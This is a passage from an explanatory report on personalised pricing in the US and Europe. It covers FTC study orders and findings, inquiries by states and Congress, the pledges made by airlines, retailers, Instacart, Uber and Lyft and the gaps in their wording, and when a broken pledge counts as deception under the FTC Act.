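Delta answered the senators' letter in 2025, but it chose what to put in its reply. An agency that can compel answers can obtain more. To find out whether the hotel in the earlier example had personalised the prices it quoted to Ana and Ben, an investigator could demand the list of data fields in the pricing software, the results of past price tests, the contract with the software vendor and managers' emails about them. Shoppers can't see any of these records by comparing prices.

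In the US, the FTC can order a company to supply information for a study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, without alleging any wrongdoing. It has sent two rounds of these orders about personalised pricing, first to companies that sell pricing tools and advice, and then to companies that sell to the public.

### What a 6(b) order can reach

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, which went to eight pricing vendors and advisers in July 2024, gives a good idea of what compulsion adds. Each company had to supply:

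- every data field its tools used, where the field came from, and how the tool handled missing data
- technical documents explaining how its tools determined prices for individuals, and how often it retrained any models
- a list of its clients, and its contracts with the ten largest
- every study it had of how its tools affected clients' prices, sales and customers

An official at each company had to swear to the answers. Any company that used software to pick out relevant documents also had to hand over its search terms, estimate how much the search had missed, and let FTC staff look at a random sample of the documents it had left out.

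The FTC defined "pricing" to include coupons, discounts and promotions, and "individual consumer" to include a device, an account or a household. A vendor therefore couldn't leave out a tool because it only issued coupons, or because it identified a customer's phone but not the customer's name.

The FTC's requests still left gaps. It told companies not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries, although they had to say who held any missing information. It also didn't ask for records of the prices individual buyers saw. Many vendors might not have had them, since a vendor can supply a hotel with a demand model and never learn what the hotel charged. The FTC asked only for each vendor's "understanding" of how clients used the tools.

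Even a complete list of data fields shows only what the pricing software could take into account. A customer's booking history might be on the list but hardly affect the price. To measure its effect, an investigator would need test results, or would have to alter the history and see whether the price changes.

### What the first study found

On 17 January 2025, FTC staff published preliminary findings based on documents from six of the eight companies: Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey (FTC, 2025).

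Some of the tools recommended prices, with updates ranging from monthly to every minute. Others sorted customers into segments for coupons and advertising, or determined which products a shopper would see first. A shop could use a ranking tool to steer new parents towards expensive thermometers without changing their prices.

Much of this isn't personalised pricing. For example, a chain might use a tool to set egg prices for a group of stores from their combined sales. But a shop could also use one person's browsing and purchases to decide whether to offer her a promotion. In the staff's example, a pharmacy excludes regular customers from a promotion on over-the-counter medicines because they would probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional buyers instead. The coupon algorithm in *Personalized Promotions in Practice* did much the same thing.

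The tools could collect detailed data, including how far down a page someone scrolled and whether they highlighted a product's name with their mouse. Several companies stressed the value of browser cookies for tracking people whose email address or phone number they didn't have.

Staff also found that clients often fed their own customer data into the tools. A vendor that holds no data about shoppers may therefore still help a shop personalise its prices. This makes records of what the two companies send each other especially useful, as with Delta and Fetcherr.

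### How many companies were using the tools?

The six companies had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothing shops, car rental companies and online casinos. Durbin (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* that the FTC had found grocers, clothing companies and others using outside firms "to help them individualize online prices", which is a stronger claim than FTC staff made.

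Staff counted the clients of any tool covered by the orders, including tools that companies had used or marketed for setting prices or sorting customers by location, purchase history "or any other variables". A grocer could be counted for buying software that sets one price for everybody in a store. Some clients were wholesalers and manufacturers that sell to other businesses. The figure of 250 clients shows that the market for these tools is substantial, but it doesn't show how many clients personalised a price.

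Several vendors said their tools raised revenue by 2% to 5%, and several claimed margin increases of 1% to 4%. Instacart advertised similar gains for Eversight. Staff took these figures from the companies' documents and marketing, and didn't say how much of the gain came from personalisation and how much came from finding a better single price, as at ZipRecruiter.

### Why the examples were invented

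Soon afterwards, the law firm BCLP pointed out in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that staff discussed only hypothetical uses of the tools. Besides the pharmacy, the examples included a betting site that shows a pop-up when a visitor seems about to leave, and a health supplies company that promotes stress-relief supplements to homeowners during a flood.

Confidentiality is probably part of the explanation. The FTC must aggregate or anonymise what it learns from a 6(b) study where necessary to protect trade secrets, and describing what a real pharmacy did could expose the pharmacy and its vendor. Staff also blacked out most of the details in the footnotes citing company documents. But they had been collecting evidence for less than six months, and they acknowledged that the documents didn't fully explain how some tools drew inferences about shoppers.

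Readers can't tell which examples closely follow a real product and which only describe something a company could do with one. Some of the companies disputed the FTC's description of their tools, denying that the tools were designed or used to set individual prices.

### The dissent and the end of the study

The FTC says its commissioners voted 3–2 to let staff publish. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accused the outgoing Democratic majority of rushing out early impressions to get another press release before President Trump took office. Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, joined his dissent. Ferguson argued that companies might cooperate less if they expected the FTC to publish damaging information before they had finished responding. He also objected to "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings".

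Ferguson was right that the examples were weak evidence. He proposed that staff finish the work and publish "a final, fact-based report". He became chairman days later, but then closed the study and said he would not release the full findings, as Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*. He also stopped taking public comments on surveillance pricing more than two months early, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

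The FTC now says that it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the first study because it had questioned "middlemen". Vendors of pricing tools may not know what their clients charge. But the FTC had demanded their contracts, client lists and studies of the tools' effects, and nobody outside the agency can check how informative these were. The commissioners, including Ferguson, had voted unanimously to launch the study.

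In April 2026 Ferguson told Congress that the FTC was looking into whether personalised pricing was happening (Hughes, 2026, *Personalized pricing a 'top priority,' US FTC commissioners tell Congress*). FTC staff had published their findings 15 months earlier.

### The orders to nine companies

On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a second study, this time of companies that set prices themselves. It sent orders to Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Richards (2026), in *FTC orders Uber, Walmart and others to explain prices and worker pay*, sets out what they must supply. Many of the demands bear on disputes that price tests and public statements have left open:

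| What the FTC demanded | What it could help to settle |
|---|---|
| Every step of any system that uses personal information to set or adjust prices | Whether Delta's fares depend on who is asking |
| When employees override the system | How closely Delta's analysts check Fetcherr's recommendations |
| Studies and experiments on pricing since January 2021 | How Instacart put shoppers into price groups, and whether a price test explains Lyft's two base prices in Atlanta |
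| Internal documents since January 2023 | What Delta planned to do with Fetcherr's software |
| How much of each customer's payment goes to the worker | Whether Uber keeps about 20% of a fare or nearer half |

The FTC counts postcodes, devices, browsing history and anything a company infers from them as personal information, so companies can't answer using a narrower definition, as Georgetown Law's technologists worried Delta might have done. But a company might have to answer yes because of a fairly innocent practice, as with New York's pricing notice, so the FTC will still have to find out how the company uses the data.

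In its questions about pay, the FTC asks whether apps use data about gig workers, such as drivers and couriers, to decide which jobs to offer them and how much to pay. Suppose one driver has often accepted $9 for a short trip and another usually holds out for $12. An app with this data could offer each driver the least they would probably accept, which would be personalised pricing applied to pay. The British drivers' records that Binns and colleagues studied couldn't show whether Uber had tailored its offers in this way, but an order to Uber might.

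The FTC has not accused any of the nine companies of breaking the law. Each has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, so no answers are due before 12 December 2026. There were no reports of a response or a delay by 5 December. If a company doesn't comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the order. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) notes that the commission hasn't said when it will publish its findings.

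Delta, JetBlue and Instacart responded by repeating that they don't use personal data to set individual prices. Delta went furthest, with Durbin quoting it as saying that it has never used, is not testing and does not plan to use any fare product that "targets customers with individualized offers based on personal data". Outsiders would struggle to disprove that claim, but someone with access to Delta's internal documents might need only one plan for a test that used customers' data.

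### The inquiries into Instacart

The FTC had already opened an investigation into Instacart's pricing tool in December 2025, soon after the Groundwork Collaborative study appeared. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats cite a Reuters story about the investigation that relied on an unnamed source. They also cite a January 2026 announcement that New York Attorney General Letitia James had demanded answers from Instacart about algorithmic pricing.

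Investigators could find out much more than the volunteers did, because Instacart's records should show how it assigned each shopper to a price group in September 2025. That would largely settle whether the assignment was random. Neither the FTC nor James seems to have published an answer. Instacart ended its item price tests in the same month that news of the FTC investigation broke, so the attention may have changed what shoppers pay without revealing how the company had set their prices.

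### Letters from California and Congress

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a wider inquiry on 27 January 2026. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, his department wrote to retailers, grocers and hotels with a large online presence, asking how they used shopping history, browsing history, location and demographics to set prices. It also asked about their pricing experiments and their policies on personalised pricing. Including hotels is useful because none of the FTC's nine orders went to a hotel company. No findings appear to be public yet.

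The House Oversight Committee wrote to Instacart, Uber, Lyft, Expedia and Booking Holdings on 5 March to ask whether they were using surveillance pricing to raise costs for consumers, according to Yahoo Finance Canada's *US House committee wants travel companies to answer questions on AI use*. Six months later the committee's Republican chairman, James Comer, wrote to Ferguson that the inquiry had reinforced the committee's concern that consumers often can't tell whether companies use their data to set prices (House Oversight Committee, 2026). He mentioned that several of the companies own patents on tracking customers' behaviour, but didn't quote any of their replies. He also asked the FTC to brief the committee's staff on its open investigations.

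Frank Pallone, the most senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has asked more detailed questions. In May he wrote to 25 retailers, among them Amazon, Costco, Kroger, Target and Walmart, and asked for answers by 26 May (House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Launches Surveillance Pricing Inquiry*, 2026). A second letter, dated 11 August, contained 19 questions. Pallone asked whether an algorithm's prices take effect automatically, who reviews them, and whether there is a limit on how high a price can go for one customer. He asked separately about discounts, both inside and outside loyalty programmes, and included a phone's battery level in his definition of customer data. (The last two questions concern tariffs, which have little to do with personalised pricing.)

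The August letter reports no answers from the 25 retailers, though some may have replied privately. Pallone's party is in the minority in the House, so he can't issue a subpoena on his own, and retailers can ignore him at little legal risk.

### Britain and the European Union

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers in the UK, has published much stronger evidence about insurance. It finished a study of home and motor insurance pricing in 2020. Insurance prices are hard to judge from outside because some customers cost more to cover. With data from the insurers, the FCA could compare what customers paid with what they were expected to cost.

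The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that insurers identified customers who were likely to renew and raised their premiums each year. About six million policyholders were paying high margins in 2018, and they would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average premium for their risk. Since January 2022, the FCA has banned insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new customers. The FCA's work shows that a regulator can measure personalised pricing and publish the results without naming companies, at least when it has data from much of an industry.

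In the EU, Swedish and Dutch consumer authorities led an investigation into the dating app Tinder. It found that Tinder had personalised the prices of its premium services without telling users. The European Commission announced in March 2024 that Tinder had agreed to tell users clearly when it used automated means to personalise a discount.

### What remains confidential

In the US, most of the evidence the FTC has published so far from companies' files is in the ten pages of staff findings from January 2025. The agency still holds the rest of what the vendors supplied, which should include clients' names, contracts, lists of data fields and studies of how the tools affected prices. If a company has marked its response confidential, the FTC must normally give the company ten days' notice before disclosing it.

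NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, asked the FTC to withdraw its proposed enforcement policy, arguing that the agency lacks evidence of "a widespread problem warranting economy-wide enforcement policy" (MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC*, 2026). The published findings do include very little about how common personalised pricing is. But the FTC closed its first study before finishing it, so the shortage of evidence isn't a good reason to think the practice is rare.

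The second study may not tell customers much about particular companies either. Richards reports that the FTC plans to publish its findings only in aggregate or anonymous form. If it announced that one of the three airlines had used browsing history to set fares, passengers wouldn't know which one, and all three could go on denying it. Passengers would know about each airline only if the FTC announced that all three had done it or that none had. To identify a single company, the FTC would probably have to bring a case against it.

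## Public pledges: why firms make them and what their words cover

Until an agency names a company, customers must rely mostly on what the company says about itself. Most of the large American companies accused of personalised pricing have denied it, but their denials usually cover less than a quick reading suggests. Knowing what buyers object to helps explain the gaps in the wording.

### What buyers object to

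*Does everyone have a price* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports two surveys of the Dutch public. In the first, in April 2016, the researchers told 1,233 respondents that web shops can adjust prices using data about a visitor, such as the visitor's country or the time of the visit. They then asked whether it was acceptable that a shop "charges different prices to different people for the same product". More than 80% objected, and about 65% still did when the practice was called a discount. Over 72% leaned towards a ban.

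The other question was about a discount based on someone's online behaviour, such as the websites they had visited. Only 16% to 17% of respondents approved, whether the discount went to them or to other people.

So people mind a discount less than "different prices", even when somebody else gets the discount. If a hotel charges Ana $100 and Ben $130, it can expect fewer objections, even from Ben, if it calls the difference a discount for Ana. The comparison isn't a perfect test of wording, because the first question didn't specify what data the shop used, and time of visit has more to do with dynamic pricing than personalised pricing.

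In November 2016 Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked another 1,202 people to rate 15 specific practices from 1 to 7. They subtracted the share who answered 1 or 2 from the share who answered 6 or 7. Here are some of the results:

| Practice | Net acceptability |
|---|---|
| A supermarket gives a discount to loyalty card holders | +32% |
| Students get a discount | +27% |
| A market trader asks less from people who look poor | −22% |
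| A supermarket charges more in a street with high rents | −48% |
| An airline raises fares when a flight is nearly full | −56% |
| A hotel booking site charges Apple users more | −75% |

Loyalty discounts were the most popular practice on the list, although Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that shops can personalise them heavily and that customers rarely see what other cardholders get. The discounts' popularity gives companies a good reason to leave them out of a pledge. But respondents disliked it when the market trader charged some people less, perhaps because the trader is guessing what people can afford.

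The respondents also disliked ordinary dynamic pricing. Delta and Uber defend their prices as responses to supply and demand, which would not have reassured these respondents much. Instacart and Walmart go further and say they don't raise prices when demand jumps.

American surveys from 2025 and 2026 point the same way but are harder to interpret. According to EMARKETER's *Surveillance pricing crackdown gains momentum*, about three in five adults told Talker Research in December 2025 that they were concerned about retailers using personal data to charge shoppers different prices. In a poll for the United Food and Commercial Workers union, roughly two-thirds of consumers believed that surveillance pricing and digital price tags would raise grocery bills. That result combines two different practices, since a digital price tag shows every shopper the same price. Foodbeast's *Instacart Confirms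 A.I. Pricing Tests That Charge Shoppers Different Amounts* cites a September 2025 Consumer Reports survey of 2,240 adults, in which 72% of Instacart users disliked the company charging people different prices for the same products. Neither article gives the exact questions, and the Dutch results show how much the wording can change the answer.

None of these surveys shows whether people would leave a shop that personalised its prices or stay for a good coupon. Plenty of people who dislike rising fares still buy plane tickets. More than half of the first Dutch sample said they had never experienced online price discrimination, so many were judging something they had only just heard about. The surveys do explain why a company accused of the practice would want to deny it quickly.

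### What the airlines said

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that many people only heard about Delta's work with Fetcherr when the three senators wrote to the airline in July 2025, and that the letter set off a backlash on social media.

In his reply for Delta, Carter wrote that the airline has never used, is not testing and does not plan to use any fare product that "targets customers with individualized prices based on personal data". Later in the letter he claimed more broadly that Delta's ticket pricing "never takes into account personal data". If Delta sorted travellers into ten groups using their booking histories and charged each group a different fare, the first statement might still be true, because no price would be individualised, but the second would be false. When Delta repeated the first statement in October 2026, it changed "prices" to "offers", which could also cover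 a coupon.

On 24 July, a week before Carter wrote his letter, a CNBC reporter asked whether American Airlines was considering using AI more for pricing (American Airlines, *AAL Q2 2025 Earnings Call* transcript, 2025). Robert Isom, the airline's chief executive, replied that some of what he had heard was "just not good", that "this is not about bait and switch", and that American would not use AI "in that way". He didn't mention personal data.

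Bloomberg Law's *American Air Says AI Setting Fares Is ‘Bait and Switch’ Move* (2025) took American Airlines CEO Robert Isom to be criticising any use of AI to set fares. AirlineGeeks' *American CEO Takes Swipe at Competition Over AI Pricing* (2025) took him to be criticising the use of AI to manipulate prices. If the second reading is right, American could personalise its fares without breaking Isom's promise, as long as it did so openly.

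JetBlue changed its wording over several days in April 2026, after deleting its advice about clearing cookies. It first told Fortune that fares on its website and app "are not determined by cached data or other personal information". In a letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the word "determined", since data could influence a fare without determining it. They asked how JetBlue defines personal data and whether it uses such data "in any capacity to inform prices", according to CX Today's *U.S. Lawmakers Question JetBlue Over Customer Data Use in Dynamic Pricing*.

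In PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question JetBlue About Surveillance Pricing Allegations*, JetBlue adds that it does not "use AI or personal data to set individual pricing". That answers the objection to the word "determined", but "individual pricing" may not cover group fares. The original statement also didn't cover fares that customers find through travel agents or comparison sites.

Airlines for America, the trade group for most big US airlines, has gone further by backing a ban on surveillance pricing. Its chief executive, Chris Sununu, testified in June 2026 at a hearing announced in the House Judiciary Committee's *The 30,000 Foot View* (2026). According to Skift's *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, he said he supported a ban "100%" and that no member airline engages in the practice. He was presumably relying on what the airlines had told him.

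### What the retailers and Instacart said

In September 2026 Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, said "We price the product, not the person" (quoted in Uss, 2026, *AI Can Tell Companies What You’re Willing to Pay*). Walmart gives the details in an undated question-and-answer page, *Low prices. Quality goods. Always*, where it denies six times that it sets a "higher individualized Walmart-controlled price". The word "higher" leaves room for personalised discounts, and "Walmart-controlled" presumably excludes prices set by independent sellers on Walmart's website.

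In one sentence, Walmart says without either qualification that it "does not base an individualized price" on a customer's browsing history, purchase history, location or several other kinds of data. Taken literally, this seems to rule out many personalised coupons too.

Walmart also said in June 2026 that it had neither plans nor the capability to personalise in-store prices, EMARKETER reports. A claim about capability is stronger than one about intentions, because an investigator could disprove it by finding software that can personalise prices. But Walmart's claim applies only to its physical shops.

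Kroger says that its electronic shelf labels have no connection to facial recognition and that it doesn't raise prices when demand rises, according to Modern Retail's *Store of the Future* (2026). Neither denial covers the loyalty discounts that Kroger tailors to each customer.

Instacart made a broader pledge when it ended its item price tests on 22 December 2025, saying that families shopping from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Consumer Reports notes that the announcement followed both a proposed federal law and the reported FTC investigation.

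In July 2026 Instacart published a longer set of commitments. It says it will never use personal information to set item prices, membership prices or fees, and won't give retailers tools to set item prices that way. It defines personal information as protected characteristics, demographic data or individual shopping behaviour. The definition leaves out device type, although Instacart separately says that a customer's device never affects fees.

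In the commitments, Instacart also says it won't allow "individualized experiments on item prices". This could be narrower than the December announcement, since a test that gave each store a different price wouldn't be individualised. Both statements concern prices on Instacart's own platform, and nothing in the December announcement stops a supermarket from using Eversight to test prices on its own shelves.

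### What Uber and Lyft said

The Rideshare Guy, a news site for drivers, reports that all the companies the House Oversight Committee wrote to in March 2026 denied using surveillance pricing. Uber said fares depend on location, time and demand, not on a customer's "individual characteristics, past behavior, or device information".

Uber's statement of principles, a single undated page, covers only the US consumer prices that Uber sets itself, which excludes restaurants' menu prices. Uber says that it doesn't personalise these prices but may use personal data for promotions that lower them. It also says that neither prices nor promotions depend on a phone's model or battery level. Riders can opt out of personalised offers.

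When Consumer Reports questioned Uber for an investigation, the company denied using "rider-specific behavioral characteristics". Consumer Reports pointed out that this didn't rule out data about groups of riders. Uber responded on 16 June with a broader denial, saying that "customer segments" don't factor into rider prices either.

Lyft published its statement on the same day. Patil lists what the base price depends on and gives "examples" of what doesn't affect it, including demographics, saved addresses and credit card type. The examples don't clearly cover a rider's history on Lyft itself. But Patil writes later that Lyft doesn't charge people more because of what they have paid before, and Lyft told Consumer Reports that it doesn't use behavioural data to set base prices.

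One of Patil's examples is a partner discount for people with a Chase Sapphire Reserve, an expensive credit card. Having the card can therefore lower what a rider pays without affecting the base price.

### The pledges side by side

The first table shows who spoke to whom and what data they ruled out. The dates are those of the main statements.

| Speaker | Date | Audience | Tense | Data ruled out |
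|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Airlines | July 2025 | Investors and reporters | Future | None named |
| Delta | July 2025 | Senators | Past, present, future | Customers' "personal data", undefined |
| JetBlue | April 2026 | Reporters | Present | Cached data, browsing history, personal information |
| Uber | June 2026 | Public | Present | Riders' personal data, device, behaviour, segments |
| Lyft | June 2026 | Riders | Present | Riders' demographics, device, saved addresses and more |
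| Instacart | July 2026 | Customers | Past, present, future | Customers' demographics and shopping behaviour |
| Walmart | September 2026 | Public | Present | Customers' identity, history, location, urgency and more |

The second table shows what each pledge covers.

| Company | Prices covered | Discounts | Vendors or partners | Random price tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Fares, by implication | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
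| Delta | Ticket prices | Same "offers" for all | Fetcherr gets no personal data | Not mentioned |
| JetBlue | Fares, first on its own site and app | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Uber | US consumer prices it sets | May be personal | Their prices excluded | Not mentioned |
| Lyft | Base prices | Vary by account | Not mentioned | Ruled out, if taken literally |
| Instacart | Items, memberships, fees | May be personal | No tools for personalising item prices | Ended for items |
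| Walmart | Prices it controls, mostly increases | Mostly outside the wording | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of these companies offers an outside check. Delta points to its public fare filings, but these don't show which fares each customer saw. Christo Wilson, who has audited Uber's and Lyft's pricing, told Consumer Reports that the two companies "won't allow for independent audits". Uber calls the factors behind its prices and discounts "sensitive intellectual property".

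Most of the companies also say nothing about random price tests, which would not break a promise that covers only personal data. Lyft's pledge is different because Patil says that riders with the same pickup and destination at the same moment "see the same upfront price".

### What the wording would still allow

It is worth working through two of the pledges to see what a company could do without breaking them. None of what follows is an accusation. Take the version of Walmart's pledge that it repeats most often, about higher individualised prices. A retailer could keep to it and still do the following:

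- **Raise the base price and hand out coupons.** Suppose a shop charges everyone $10. It raises the price to $12 and uses purchase histories to send $2 coupons to nine customers in ten. The tenth pays $12, but so would anybody else without a coupon, so the shop hasn't set a higher price for that customer.
- **Change what people see first.** The shop could show expensive brands at the top of the page to customers who rarely compare prices. Walmart says that it may personalise search results and recommendations.
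- **Use the neighbourhood as a proxy.** Walmart lists geography among the ordinary factors in its prices. A chain could charge more in branches whose customers have nowhere else to shop, while treating everyone in each branch alike.
- **Leave it to other sellers.** If an independent seller personalised its own prices on the retailer's website, the retailer wouldn't control those prices.

The coupon strategy would be an odd choice for Walmart, which advertises steady low prices instead of frequent promotions. It would be harder to notice at Lyft, where advertised discounts are common, although Lyft says it doesn't inflate prices before discounting them.

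Delta's pledge has different gaps. "Fare product" and "ticket pricing" may not include seat selection, bags or upgrades offered after booking. This could be important because Hauenstein had said that Delta's technology could predict what people would pay for "premium products related to the base fares", a remark the senators cited, according to The Star's *Delta Air assures US lawmakers it will not personalize fares using AI* (2025). If Delta offered Ana an upgrade for $60 and Ben the same upgrade for $90 because of what each had bought before, it could argue that their ticket prices were identical.

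The other gap is the meaning of "personal data", which Georgetown Law's technologists had already questioned. An airline that defined the term narrowly could use proxies to charge business travellers more and still say, truthfully under that definition, that it had used no personal data. Delta could close both gaps with a few more sentences, and the House members' letter of November 2025 gave it an opportunity to do so.

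### The retailers' case for loyalty offers

Retail trade groups argue that the exemption for discounts is good for shoppers. The Retail Industry Leaders Association (RILA) represents Best Buy, Home Depot and about 200 other companies. RILA's *Competition is at the Center of Pricing, Not Personal Data* says that its industry doesn't use personal data "to raise prices on individual shoppers" and that restrictions should leave room for tools that save people money. In *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, Durbin (2026) quotes a similar defence of "personalized offers" from the National Retail Federation. FMI, which represents grocers, has also asked senators to preserve loyalty programmes.

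RILA gives five examples of prices that help shoppers: weekly promotions, loyalty rewards, digital coupons, clearance sales and markdowns on food close to its sell-by date. Three of these need no personal data, so a rule against personalised pricing could still allow them. Loyalty rewards and coupons don't always need it either, since a shop can give every member the same offer.

The argument is stronger for offers that only make sense for some people. Instacart describes a retailer that sends a discount to customers who haven't shopped there for a while. If the retailer had to give everyone the same discount, it might not offer one at all. As in the four-buyer example, a lower price for someone who would otherwise go without can leave everybody else no worse off.

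But Instacart also says it uses shopping data in this way "always to lower the price you pay, never to raise it". That is only meaningfully true if the base price is what the retailer would have charged without personalised discounts. The coupon company in *Personalized Promotions in Practice* did well partly by sending smaller discounts to customers who would have bought anyway. Those customers might have preferred one modest discount for everyone. An exemption for discounts seems reasonable if a retailer can show it hasn't raised the base price to pay for them.

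RILA also argues that competition keeps retailers honest, because shoppers who lose trust can go elsewhere. That would give retailers a good reason not to anger shoppers, but shoppers can't react to personalised pricing they don't notice. Competition also doesn't necessarily keep personal data out of prices. In the Thisse and Vives model, rival sellers compete by offering each buyer a personal price.

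### Are the pledges worth anything?

On a sceptical view, a company loses nothing by making these pledges, whether they are true or false. Every denial described here came after bad publicity or in response to questions from officials, reporters or customers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Senator Gallego had accused Delta of giving investors and the public different accounts. Some promises are also easy to drop. Patil's post ends with a notice that its statements about pricing strategy may be "forward-looking" and that Lyft has no obligation to update them unless the law requires it.

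A company's denial that it personalises prices is weaker evidence if companies that do personalise would often deny it too. Suppose we estimate a 20% chance that a company personalises its prices, and assume that every company that doesn't will say so. If half of the companies that do would also deny it, a denial lowers our estimate to about 11%. If nine in ten would, our estimate falls only to about 18%. All of the companies in the House inquiry denied the practice, which could mean that none of them does it or that companies deny it whether or not they do it.

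The best reason to take pledges seriously is that a false one is risky. Suppose a false denial saves a company $20 million in sales but would cost it an extra $200 million in lost customers and any legal penalties if the truth came out. Lying then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. Shoppers are unlikely to expose the lie, but employees, software vendors and opponents in a lawsuit might. Specific wording adds to the risk because it is easier to disprove. One data file could disprove Carter's statement that Fetcherr receives no personal information, but it is hard to imagine what would disprove Isom's.

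The FTC's orders of October 2026 should have raised the chance that a false denial by any of the nine companies that received them would be exposed. Delta, JetBlue and Instacart repeated their denials knowing they would soon have to give the agency their records, so the new denials are somewhat better evidence than the old ones.

A pledge can also come with a change in a firm's pricing. Instacart stopped tests that had charged people different prices for the same eggs. Customers benefit from consistent prices whether or not the tests used personal data, although they may not pay less on average.

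Support for an industry-wide ban is harder to interpret. It could be a costly commitment, since a ban would bind airlines that might later want to personalise prices, or it could serve their interests. In the Thisse and Vives model, two sellers earn more when neither can personalise, because they no longer undercut each other for individual customers. That result can reverse when many people wouldn't buy at a single price, so it may not hold for airlines.

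The most useful pledges cover the prices customers see rather than the data the software uses, because customers can check them. An Instacart customer can't tell whether the company used her shopping history to set the price of cereal. But if she and a neighbour open the app at the same time, choose the same store and see different item prices, Instacart has broken its pledge.

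## When breaking or bending a pledge is against the law

Federal law doesn't generally forbid American companies to personalise prices, and they don't have to promise not to. But once a company has made that promise, breaking it can be illegal even if the pricing itself would have been lawful.

### What makes a pledge deceptive

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) restates the test for deception that the agency has used since the 1980s. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do.

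If the hotel that quoted Ben $130 because of his past bookings had announced that it never uses personal data to set room prices, the FTC would have to prove that the announcement was false and that it mattered to guests. Courts usually presume that an explicit claim matters, and the surveys suggest that most people care about this one. The FTC wouldn't have to show that the hotel meant to deceive anyone. The announcement would still be false if a software vendor had added booking histories to the model without telling the hotel.

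Most of the work would go into proving that the announcement was false, since the evidence is inside the hotel's systems. The FTC may be able to avoid having to prove this. It has long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a hotel could be breaking the law by making the announcement if its managers had never checked what data their software used. That principle comes from product advertising cases, and it is less clear how far a court would extend it to a pledge about pricing.

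A pledge can also be deceptive when it is literally true. The FTC quotes a 1950 court ruling that "to tell less than the whole truth is a well-known method of deception". Suppose the hotel promises never to set a "higher individualised price", then raises its base price and emails a coupon to everyone except Ben. The hotel could defend each word of the promise, but a court would ask how a reasonable guest understood it, and many guests would take it to mean that data about them can't make their stay cost more. Careful qualifications protect a company only if customers are likely to notice and understand them.

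Vague pledges, like Isom's for American Airlines, carry less legal risk than specific ones, like Carter's for Delta. Unfortunately, this gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

Congress left airlines out of Section 5 and gave the Department of Transportation the power to act against their deceptive practices. The FTC could order Delta, United and JetBlue to answer questions for its study, but if the answers showed that an airline's pledge was false, the Department of Transportation would normally have to bring the case. States can't easily bring such cases instead, because a 1978 federal law stops them from regulating airline prices. The plaintiffs suing Delta and JetBlue will probably have to show that the same law doesn't block their claims.

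### How Google paid for a broken promise

The FTC has punished many companies for breaking promises about privacy. Google was caught twice within about a year. In 2011 the FTC accused it of using Gmail customers' information to launch a social network, Buzz, after promising to ask before using their data for a new purpose. Google paid nothing, but it agreed to an order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside privacy audits for 20 years.

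Google had also told people who used Apple's Safari browser that Safari's default settings would keep them from getting its advertising cookies. In February 2012 a Stanford researcher, Jonathan Mayer, reported that Google was getting around those settings to place the cookies. Google said it hadn't anticipated this and that the help page with the promise dated from 2009. It still paid $22.5 million for breaking the 2011 order, without admitting liability.

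At the time, Google's penalty was the FTC's largest for violating one of its orders, but it equalled only about five hours of the company's revenue. Companies with old or undated pledges on their websites face a similar risk, because engineers can make a statement false long after another department wrote it. Mayer had an advantage that a price investigator lacks, because a cookie is stored on the user's own computer, where anyone can look for it.

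A company that breaks a pricing pledge for the first time would probably face something like Google's first settlement. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can obtain an order and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Refunds have been harder to get since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC couldn't use its usual, faster route to them. Under the slower route that remains, the FTC has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies still agree to refunds in settlements. Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds in December 2025, in a case about delivery fees, refunds and subscriptions rather than its price tests.

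Two narrower federal rules, both mentioned by the FTC, allow fines for a first violation. One is a law that requires sellers of online subscriptions to disclose all the important terms before taking payment details. The other prohibits misleading fees for live events and short-term lodging. A hotel that misled guests about a personalised fee could therefore be fined sooner than a supermarket that misled shoppers about the price of milk.

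State prosecutors have more freedom. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California district attorneys over differences between the prices it showed customers in the car park and inside the shop. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but many state consumer laws let them sue over false statements. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* describes "a growing wave of class actions" about the use of data in pricing. These plaintiffs usually have to show a loss, which means arguing about what they would have paid without the personalisation. That is difficult even for economists with the seller's records.

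### The FTC's proposed policy

Section 5 can apply even to a company that has made no pledge, because hiding something can be deceptive too. Under the policy that the FTC proposed on 19 August 2026, a company that personalises a price when customers reasonably expect it not to should clearly disclose:

- that the price is personalised
- the basis for personalising it, such as an estimate of the customer's willingness to pay
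- the types of data it used

The FTC suggests that a company could satisfy the policy by disclosing that a price reflects the customer's willingness to pay, estimated from earlier purchases on the same account. Calling the price "specially selected" would not be enough.

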